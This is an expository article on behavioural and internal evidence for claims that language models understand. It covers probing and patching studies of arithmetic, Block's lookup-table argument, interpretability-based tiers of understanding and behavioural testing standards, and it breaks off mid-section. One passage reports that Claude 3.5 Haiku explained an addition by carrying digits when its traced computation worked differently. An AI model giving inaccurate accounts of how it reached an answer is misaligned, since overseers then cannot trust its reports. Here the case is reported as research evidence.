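# Internal and behavioural evidence for claims that language models understand

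## What counts as behavioural and internal evidence

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and people disagree about whether any of this amounts to understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Both sides draw on two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what a model outputs for given inputs. Internal evidence is what researchers find in the computation that produces those outputs.

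Addition is a convenient example of the difference between behavioural and internal evidence. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Meta's Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, while the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got 80.5% and 77.2%.

These answers show that Llama3.1-8B is nearly always right in this range, but not how it gets there. Ten thousand sums are few enough that the training text might have contained most of them, so the model could have stored the answers. It could instead use a general procedure, or a large collection of narrow rules that together produce the right answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internals of several models to find out which of these methods they use.

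More behavioural evidence can also narrow the possible explanations. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, adds seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. There are about 10^14 such problems, far more than any training text could hold, so stored answers can't fully explain this accuracy. But the result doesn't show whether the model uses a general procedure or a collection of rules.

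A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is another output, and it can be a poor guide to the method the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their own company, Anthropic. The model gave 95 for 36+59 and, when asked how, described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the computation and found a rough estimate of the total alongside a separate calculation of the last digit. Internal evidence can, at least sometimes, distinguish between methods that produce identical answers.

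### From tokens to activations

All these models are transformers, a network design that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Llama 3 8B the prompt "36+59=" is four tokens, since every number up to 999 has a token of its own. The network turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that something computed at "36" can reach the "=" sign. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing list:

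new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the computation has worked, "95" gets the highest score.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay the same after training. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect brain map with an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the recordings still don't amount to an explanation. Researchers also need a way to find out what the activations do.

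### Behavioural, decoding and causal evidence

Behavioural evidence takes the least equipment to collect. The test with 10,000 sums, for example, would also work on a model whose owner keeps the weights private.

Decoding evidence is a finding that some piece of information can be read out of a model's activations. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train while leaving the language model unchanged. Levy and Geva, for example, fed the numbers up to 2,000 to the model one at a time and recorded the activations at each layer. They trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers, chosen at random, and tested them on the other 200. Each probe for a digit, such as the tens digit, maps the activations to a point in a plane. Training adjusts the mapping so that the ten possible digits fall at evenly spaced points on a circle, and the angle of a new point then gives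 the digit. On the test numbers, the probes recovered all the digits of a number in Llama 3 8B about 91% of the time, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe for the number as a single quantity succeeded in under 1% of cases.

Probes can also locate information within a model. Nikankin and colleagues trained one to read the answer to an arithmetic problem from Llama3-8B. It succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model's layers.

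A researcher supplies the right labels when training a probe, and the language model does not use the probe to produce its output. The model may also carry information that does not affect its output. To test whether the output depends on that information, researchers need causal evidence, a finding that changing an internal state changes the output in the way a hypothesis predicts. They get it by intervening while the model runs, commonly through patching or ablation.

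Patching copies activations from one run into another. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, suspected that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. In their example, 347+231 is 578 and 261+512 is 773. If they are right, copying the "units" neurons' activations from the second run into the first should change only the last digit, making the answer 573, and it did. Patching worked less consistently across 200 pairs of additions. In Llama 3 8B it produced the intended answer 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. None of these pairs involved carrying, the hard part of column addition. These results suggest that the neurons help produce their digits, but that the hypothesis misses much of how the models add.

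Ablation removes a component, for instance by replacing its activations with their average over many prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used it to test a circuit, a set of connected components they believed performed arithmetic. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, the model kept 96% of its performance, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. Ablation mostly shows that a part matters, while patching can show what content the part carries, because the researcher predicts a specific wrong answer.

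Decoding and causal evidence can differ sharply within one study. Levy and Geva read the digits with 91% accuracy, then tried to edit them. They flipped the circular pattern for one digit, which should turn 375 into 325, and the model produced the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, and about half the results came close to the target, so the pattern does have some causal role. They suggest that the model may also hold the same information in other forms, or may have passed some of it on before the edit.

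The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division outside arithmetic, to a classic psychological test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is away. Behavioural evidence is the model's answer when asked where Maxi will look. Decoding evidence would be a probe that recovers where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it actually is. For causal evidence, researchers would change the encoded belief from blue to green and check whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues report a successful experiment of this kind with geography. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When they suppressed the internal features for Texas and activated those for California, the output became Sacramento.

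### Two meanings of "understands"

Suppose a printed table with 10,000 entries and a pocket calculator both give the correct sum for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Does either understand addition in that range?

Some people use "understands" to mean having an ability across a range of cases. They have to treat the calculator and the table alike, since the two have the same abilities over this range. Others mean that a system has the ability through the right kind of inner organisation. They can credit the calculator with something the table lacks, but may well require more than that before saying a system understands. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as resting on concepts, which are internal models of things and situations that include knowledge of causes. They ask whether language models build anything similar. They also ask whether huge systems of statistical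 correlations might produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations shortcuts.

Which evidence counts depends partly on what "understanding" means. If understanding is an ability, a test observes it directly. The main worry is that nobody can test every case, and internal evidence helps to predict the untested ones. If understanding requires a certain internal organisation, internal evidence bears directly on the claim and right answers are indirect evidence. Two people can accept every experimental result above and still disagree about whether Llama understands addition, because they mean different things by "understands".

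This choice settles only part of the question. A claim of ability across a wide enough range starts to constrain how the model is organised, because no stored table could cover 10^14 problems. The organisational meaning also needs a standard for the "right" organisation, which measuring activations can't supply. Schools teach addition by carrying the 1, but other general methods exist. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that their models add by something like turning the hand of a clock, while Nikankin and colleagues, working on partly the same models, describe many narrow rules. Whether either would count as understanding is a further question. Van Duijn and colleagues warn here against what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias, which includes dismissing a capacity because a system achieves it in an unfamiliar way. An example would be requiring a language model to carry digits as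 a child does.

### What makes evidence trustworthy

Evidence can deserve trust because it separates understanding from imitations of it. The likelihood ratio makes this exact:

P(evidence | understanding) / P(evidence | no understanding)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the result if the model understands, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if the model doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the result isn't evidence either way. Otherwise, we multiply our prior odds by the ratio. The example below uses invented numbers and starts from even odds.

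| Result | P if it understands | P if it does not | Ratio | Probability of understanding afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model passes a test that leaked into its training data | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 61% |
| Model passes a fresh, varied test | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Probe finds the relevant information, with no further checks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Well-controlled intervention has the predicted effect | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 89% |

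For the leaked test, 0.95/0.60 is about 1.58, so even odds become 1.58 to 1, a probability of 1.58/2.58, or 61%. On these numbers, behavioural and internal evidence can each be weak or strong. The difference comes almost entirely from the third column, the chance that a model without understanding would produce the same result.

Good experimental design lowers that chance. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a small example, using probes for the last digit of a number. The probe was right 84% of the time on a model that had learned nine-digit addition, but only 11% of the time on one that had learned three-digit addition, where guessing gives 10%. So this probe would not reach 84% on just any network that adds.

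Failures are also evidence. With the same invented numbers, failing the leaked test lowers the probability that a model understands to 11%, while failing the fresh test lowers it to 14%. Because the leaked test is easy, passing it is weak evidence, but failing it is slightly stronger evidence than failing the fresh test. This assumes that the failure probabilities are right, and van Duijn and colleagues list several things, such as prompt format or limits on the output, that can make a model fail at something it can do.

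Ratios from separate results can be multiplied only if their errors are independent, so that a model without understanding that passes the test is no likelier than other such models to pass the intervention. In that case, the fresh test and the intervention together give 8.5 × 8 = 68, which raises even odds to a probability of about 98.6% that the model understands. But if both studies use only sums below 100, a set of rules that happens to work in that range might pass both. Suppose a model that lacks understanding and has already passed the test has a 0.50 chance of producing the intervention's result, rather than 0.10. The second ratio then falls from 8 to 1.6 and the combined probability to 93%, which makes the chance of error nearly five times as high. Nobody knows these probabilities for real models, partly because there is no agreed set of models that certainly do or don't understand.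 The formula is mainly useful for making people state what they think a model without understanding would do.

Evidence can also be trustworthy in the sense that it predicts success on unfamiliar inputs. Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble those a model was trained on, and out-of-distribution when they differ systematically from them. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, using 100 problems for each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. At 20 digits, most models were already making a noticeable share of errors. A perfect record on short sums would therefore have been a poor basis for predicting accuracy on long ones. Length is also not a simple measure of unfamiliarity,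 since GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because it receives digits in groups of three.

The same problem applies to internal findings. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J encodes numbers, so an account of its sums below 100 may not apply to larger ones. The distinction also applies to methods such as probing. Levy and Geva tested their probes on 200 held-out numbers from the same range as the training numbers, so that test was in-distribution. They also tried a harder test, using numbers spelled out as words, and report evidence that the probes worked there too.

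Two people can trust a model equally to perform a task and still disagree about whether it understands the task. Bie and colleagues found that many addition errors were wrong carries at borderline columns, where the digits add up to 9 or 10, and that these errors looked largely independent of one another. If a model makes such an error with probability p at each borderline column, its chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1−p)^n. With an invented p of 2%, that is 90% for five borderline columns and 55% for thirty. One person may conclude that the model understands addition but executes it carelessly, and another that it doesn't understand addition at all, but both would forecast the same scores.

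## The case for trusting internal evidence more

A printed table and a pocket calculator can give identical sums, but people who trust internal evidence more think it matters that the calculator computes them and the table only stores them. This dispute is older than language models. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, Alan Turing proposed a behavioural test for thinking machines in 1950, and in 1980 John Searle argued that no amount of behavioural success could settle whether a machine thinks. A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block made a similar argument by imagining a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table.

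### Block's lookup table

Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He began by improving the definition on his opponents' behalf. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge. On his version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. His argument against even this version has four premises:

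1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. Some of those strings are conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. A large and clever team could in principle list them all.
3. A very simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything.
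4. This machine has no intelligence. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".

So a system can be able to reply sensibly without being intelligent. Whether its behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. The argument doesn't depend on the one-hour limit, since a longer list would cover any longer test of fixed length.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A critic could say that we normally judge intelligence by what a system can do, and that Block is just redefining the word. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves onto the other board. Once we learn the method, we stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is brilliant, without changing what "brilliant" means. The machine likewise repeats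 replies that came from the people who wrote the list.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test could show that the machine isn't intelligent. Block considers asking it about news more recent than its list, but answers that it could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who hasn't heard any news for 25 years.

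### What survives for real models

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many replies. Suppose the interrogator can choose from 10,000 remarks at every turn, an invented figure that is surely far too low, and the machine stores one reply for each possible sequence of remarks. After n turns it needs 10,000^n replies. For 20 turns that is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

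In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) sets aside the size of Block's machine, because the machine is logically possible and he thinks that is enough. It is enough for Block's purpose, since a definition has to hold in every possible case and one possible exception refutes it. But a question about evidence concerns systems that could actually exist. An imitation that can't exist doesn't raise the chance that a model without understanding would pass the test, so it doesn't lower the likelihood ratio. Someone could therefore accept Block's whole argument and still treat a long, varied conversation as excellent evidence.

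Real models are also far too small to hold such a table. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. A model of that size has to produce most of its replies by computation that covers many cases at once. This rules out pure lookup, but not a mixture of lookup and more general computation. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite research in which models recite training text word for word, use statistics about short word sequences and exploit shallow correlations.

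Only the principle that method matters carries over to real models. Using it against behavioural evidence requires a further, empirical claim that methods that need little computation or memory, alone or combined, do well on the tests people actually run. Block's table doesn't support that claim, and Weizenbaum's program supports it only a little, for short conversations with unsuspecting people.

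### Grzankowski on the "Sparks" study

Grzankowski criticises "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of GPT-4, about 150 pages long, that Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft released in 2023. He calls its method black-box interpretability. The researchers wrote prompts and studied the outputs without examining the model's inner workings. They drew on psychological research on intelligence and set tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, often asking for unusual combinations so that GPT-4 could not just recall an answer. When GPT-4 got a formula wrong in one conversation about mathematics, they judged from the rest of the conversation that the mistake didn't reflect a lack of understanding. They admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal", and concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general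 intelligence.

Grzankowski objects to borrowing tests from human and animal psychology, not to how easy the tasks were. Psychologists know from evolutionary biology and from examining brains that children's brains work much like adults', so when a child passes a test about where someone will look for cookies, they can reasonably explain the child's answer as they would an adult's. Their grounds are similar, if weaker, for a crow that bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle. They have no such background knowledge about GPT-4, which has also trained on more text than any child will ever see.

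The same test could therefore be valid for people but not for models. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) call this position differential construct validity in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*. They gave a written false-belief task to GPT-3, a much older model, which chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. They concluded that such scores could not show whether the model attributes beliefs or the task is a poor measure of that ability.

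Grzankowski also worries about mimicry. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators varied the crowd, the handler and the horse's blinders, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading people's involuntary cues. Grzankowski concedes that observing more behaviour exposed this mimic, but doubts that it always would. He takes an example from Bender and Koller, in which a clever octopus taps into a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and then replies in place of each of them. The octopus learns flexibly and doesn't follow a script, but when it sends "coconut" it isn't guided by what the word means.

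Grzankowski holds that thinking requires a system to handle symbols at least partly because of their meaning. He borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of how that could happen. An animal's brain might have a state that occurs reliably when fruit hangs overhead. If learning connects that state to reaching upwards because the state occurs with fruit, the state has come to represent fruit. A language model's activations could come to represent things in the same way through training. Researchers can use inner interpretability, Grzankowski's name for work on activations and weights, to look for both the correlation and how the model uses it.

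Grzankowski's disappointing example is how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone not yet named. The model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2022) traced this to a circuit that finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. A competent speaker could use the facts that John is giving the milk and that people rarely give things to themselves. Grzankowski judges that the circuit does nothing like this and that its process is dumb. His encouraging example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in a board game. Its predictions appear to depend on an internal encoding of the board.

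The name circuit is a better basis for an argument about real models than Block's table, because it exists in a real model and the table is hypothetical. Unlike the table, the circuit would also get some sentences wrong, which would expose it. Given "After John and Mary went to the shops, John lost his wallet, and a stranger returned it to", a model that used only the three steps would answer "Mary", while a reader who follows the story would answer "John". Anyone could run that test without looking inside the model, but it is much easier to think of once the circuit is known. Researchers can use internal evidence to decide which imitation to test for.

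### Access to the numbers and access to their meaning

People judging one another can draw on years of acquaintance, on what the other person does as well as says, and on the knowledge that they are built alike. With a language model, they mostly have text. But Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a model's internal operations with a precision that no biological brain allows, and can do the same with its training history. This requires access to the model's weights, which for many leading models only the company that made them has.

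Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models like ChatGPT have beliefs and desires, which on their account requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. Drawing largely on interpretability research, they conclude that the models have robust internal representations. They find the evidence for dispositions to act, which comes from how models behave in games, suggestive but not decisive. The firmer conclusion about representations fits the view that internal evidence is stronger, although it may also mean that having a representation is a less demanding condition than having a goal.

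Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to some process of selection, such as training. A complete record of a model's activations doesn't directly show whether any of these conditions is met, so researchers still have much to work out. A state can even meet the first condition without meeting the second. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe that recovers a list of game moves from a model's activations and has learned the rules during its own training. The probe could then work out the position on the board even if the model never did.

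Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar worry about climate models. A classifier with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, and nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams.

Internal evidence is also hard to interpret in practice, because single neurons rarely stand for single things. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of features while using only a few at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the reliability of this method is disputed.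 The features it finds may fail on new data, split or merge the ones the model uses, or be statistical artefacts, and people can mislabel them.

Grzankowski adds that the most detailed description may be the wrong kind. If Sam is waving a book around, a neuroscientist could describe his brain chemistry, and a friend could say that he is trying to swat a fly. Both explanations may be true, but only the friend's mentions what Sam believes and wants. Complete access to a model removes the problem of missing data, but researchers still need hypotheses and experiments to interpret the data, and these can go wrong as in any science.

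### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz have the most developed proposal for using internal findings to support claims that a model understands. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects connect. They then distinguish three kinds of connection and look for a mechanism behind each.

Conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. Its evidence is the discovery of features, and the best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder. Beckmann and Queloz go through three findings about it:

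- Sensitivity: the feature activates when the bridge comes up, whether in a phrase such as "the colored bridge in SF", in other languages or in pictures.
- Specificity: it reaches its strongest activations only when the bridge is present, though similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks may activate it weakly.
- Causal effect: when the researchers raised the feature, the model steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

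Sensitivity alone would also be consistent with a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks. Specificity makes those readings unlikely, but the feature could still be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. The intervention rules that out, because later layers respond to the feature. The intervention is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since ten times the normal maximum is far above any level the feature reaches on its own. A stronger test of ordinary use would suppress the feature while the model answers a normal question about the bridge, and check whether the answer gets worse in the expected way.

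The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects features to one another as facts. Beckmann and Queloz attribute most of this work to the MLP layers. In an idealised picture, when a strong Golden Gate Bridge feature enters such a layer, a large learned weight switches on a feature for being in San Francisco. Interventions in several studies support the general claim that MLP layers recall such facts, but a finding about a Claude model shows a messier process. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes several sports, while another responds to the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Facts also change, and the main evidence that a model can keep up with a changing situation is again Othello-GPT.

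At the top is principled understanding, in which one general procedure takes the place of many stored facts. The main evidence comes from a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained only on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12, so that 55+71 gives 13. The network memorised its training examples first and much later began to solve new ones, a delayed shift that researchers call grokking. By then it was treating numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it in effect gave every candidate answer c the score

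score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

using five values of k, each of which is a circle that turns at a different speed. With k = 1 the right answer scores 1, but a candidate one too high scores 0.998, so the circle barely separates them. With k = 20, a value chosen here for illustration, that neighbour drops to 0.44, but a candidate 17 too high scores 0.998. Only the right answer does well on all five circles, so it has the highest total.

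This circuit would work for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network never saw, and the researchers supported their account with ablations. It is probably the clearest known example of a network replacing memorised cases with a principle. The network is very small, though, and performs only one task. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in large models, but those are harder to describe as completely.

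### Heuristics alongside the higher tiers

Beckmann and Queloz describe "a motley mix of mechanisms" in large models, ranging from recitation through shallow heuristics to the mechanisms of the three tiers. Many of these run in parallel with little central control, and Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. They do not claim that large models usually work like the modular-addition network.

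Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a way to partly separate memorisation from reasoning. They measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. The error rises a lot for weights that serve many kinds of input and hardly at all for weights that serve only a few special cases. When they removed the special-case components, the model largely lost its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

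Worse circuits can also override a good one. Studies of syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one of the same kind about apples being fruits.

This concession supports the case for internal evidence because, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, even broad success on tests can't show whether a few unifying mechanisms produced it or many shallow ones. But it also weakens the case, because finding an impressive circuit doesn't show that the circuit produced any particular answer. Researchers would also have to show how much it contributed to that answer and how often other mechanisms override it. Beckmann and Queloz accept this limitation. They think models have some genuine understanding, but that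 it doesn't warrant the trust we place in human understanding, because it is buried among heuristics, while human understanding is driven by the search for a few principles that explain many things.

### Minds built differently

If understanding depends on inner workings, we risk denying it to anything that doesn't work as we do. Block considers this risk by imagining Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to process information quite differently from us. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. He thinks psychologism avoids this mistake because it rules out only certain processes, such as looking up replies that other people wrote.

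That answer works, but only for ruling out intelligence. Block admits he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. He is also unsure what to say if humans turned out to work like his machine. He suggests that the word "intelligence" might be tied to whatever humans do, in which case he would have to call the machine intelligent. His position would then depend on the empirical assumption that we aren't lookup tables, which seems very safe.

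The later writers are also fairly open to unfamiliar mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz count adding by rotating points on five circles as understanding of the highest kind, though no school teaches addition that way. Grzankowski allows for alien intelligence and says that being different from us doesn't count against GPT-2 Small. He still rejects its name circuit because it looks more like mechanical pattern matching than thinking, but he is judging that one process without applying a general rule.

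Trott and colleagues, who also draw on Block's work, describe the underlying problem as how detailed a criterion for understanding should be. A criterion based only on behaviour, or on very general functions, may count too many systems as understanding, while one that specifies the mechanism closely may exclude too many. Evidence from inside a model doesn't show how detailed the criterion should be.

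### The need for a theory of understanding

The name circuit also shows why a circuit needs a theory before it counts as evidence of understanding. Grzankowski uses it as his example of a dumb process, while Beckmann and Queloz list it among the circuits in real language models that support their top tier. They agree on what Wang and colleagues found but apply different tests to it. Grzankowski asks whether the model handles "John" and "gave" because of what they mean, and dropping repeated names doesn't require that. Beckmann and Queloz ask whether one reusable procedure covers many separate cases, and the name circuit is such a procedure.

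Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that findings of this kind bear on the debate only within a theoretical account of understanding. This weakens the idea that researchers could tell whether a model understands just by looking inside it. But behavioural tests depend on theory too, so this is no reason to favour them. Block doubted that anyone could define a "sensible" reply without circularity, but he had to grant his opponents such a definition. Trott and colleagues could not interpret their false-belief scores without deciding what the task measures.

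A theory is most useful as a check when researchers commit to it before they look at the circuit, because someone who chooses the standard afterwards can make almost any mechanism pass or fail. For example, a researcher who thinks that understanding "give" requires representing who gives and who receives can say so in advance and predict how the output should change when an intervention swaps the two, a test that the name circuit would fail.

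## The case for trusting behaviour more

More measurements of the name circuit wouldn't settle whether it amounts to understanding. People who trust behaviour more think such disputes arise from studying a model's internals instead of its behaviour. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets an exam. On this view, a model that handles the whole range of questions about a subject understands it, and its internals are at best a sign that it will handle them.

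### Understanding as answering questions well

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, give this view its most exact form. They point out that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. They therefore define a subject, which they call a scope, as a set of questions with a probability attached to each, plus a rule that scores every answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

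average score over the scope ≥ passing grade

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ a very small limit

Their example values are 0.7 for the passing grade and one in a thousand for the limit. The second condition excludes a system that does well on average but occasionally gives an answer that nobody who understood the subject would give. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question, since it is a poor reply to 1+1 but an excellent one to a famous unsolved problem. The scope should also include natural rewordings of each question, so that a system can't pass by matching particular phrases.

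Leyton-Brown and Shoham defend the definition with a principle from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that our whole conception of a thing consists in its conceivable practical effects. On this view, if two systems would answer every question equally well, their internals have no bearing on whether they understand. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to say that Block's lookup table understands, but this matters little in practice because nobody could build it.

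The standard is hard to meet. In November 2023, testers told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C started first, which can't be determined from this information. ChatGPT answered B, then switched to C after a reminder that events have duration, and it explained both answers confidently. The testers concluded that the models of the time understood only very narrow areas, such as the capital cities of countries. Models have improved a great deal since, so that conclusion would need new tests.

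Machine-learning researchers often define "capability" in terms of behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, that stays clearly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "a regularity in model behavior" and warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed question, because ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer could also explain the failure.

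### How many questions it takes

Most scopes contain too many questions to ask, so examiners have to take a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a sufficient sample size. Suppose each answer is right or wrong, and we want the measured success rate to be within e of the true rate, with a probability of at most d that it is further off. Then we need

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²)

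To know the success rate within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, we set both e and d to 0.05. The top of the fraction is ln(40), about 3.689, and the bottom is 0.005. Dividing gives 737.8, so 738 questions are enough. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many.

The size of the scope isn't in the formula, so a sample of 738 works as well for 10^14 possible problems as for 10,000. The guarantee is also the same whether the model uses stored answers, a collection of narrow rules or a general procedure, and this is probably the best thing about the behavioural approach.

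Testing for ridiculous answers takes more questions because they are rare. Suppose the limit is 1 in 2,000, which would give a system about a 95% chance of getting through a 100-question exam without a ridiculous answer. A system exactly at the limit would have about a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 questions without one, since (1 − 1/2000)^6000 ≈ 0.05. A clean run of that length supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below the limit. Hoeffding's formula with e = 0.0005 would require more than 7 million questions, because it allows for a success rate near 50%, where results vary most. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a tighter bound, named after Chernoff, and suggest about 1,000 questions for the average score and 10,000 for ridiculous answers. If a person judges each answer for $10, the larger test costs $100,000, and developers would need to repeat it whenever they retrained the model.

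Asking a system for explanations could reduce the number of test questions needed. Suppose multiplication is half the scope being tested, and the system states its procedure for multiplying. Examiners can check the procedure and sample questions only from the other half. An error of 10 points in that half is an error of 5 points overall, so 185 questions give the same precision as 738 questions across the whole scope.

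This saving assumes that the system uses the procedure it states, but Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers in another way. The assumption is safe if the model writes a program and the answer comes from running it. Otherwise it is a claim about the model's internals, which examiners can't justify if they look only at behaviour.

### Where the guarantee stops

Hoeffding's guarantee covers only questions drawn at random from the same distribution as the test. Suppose a model gets 95% on 738 random sums of numbers below 100. We can be 95% confident that its true rate on such sums is at least 90%. But if one sum in five in actual use has much longer numbers, the test guarantees nothing about those, so the guaranteed rate in use is only 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. The true rate may be far higher, but the sample gives us no reason to expect it. The worry is realistic, because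 Bie and colleagues found that accuracy fell as numbers grew longer.

A model can also have a good average and still have a weakness inside the scope. If one sum in 1,000 has some awkward feature, the model could get all such sums wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point, and there is a 48% chance that a sample of 738 sums contains none of them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, and they suggest adding to the list of ridiculous answers as new ones turn up.

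The formula also assumes that the questions are independent random draws. Few published tests are random samples of the questions people will actually ask, and contamination can make the sampled questions easier for the model than the rest.

### Belief and acceptance

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a draft from May 2026, Friedman and Duede criticise internal evidence directly. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but their argument matters for understanding too, since someone who understands a subject presumably has beliefs about it.

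They criticise a common way of looking for beliefs inside a model. Researchers find an internal state, often with a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones, and compare it with a list of properties that beliefs have. On Herrmann and Levinstein's list, for example, beliefs are mostly true, are consistent with one another, occur across many topics and help to produce the system's behaviour.

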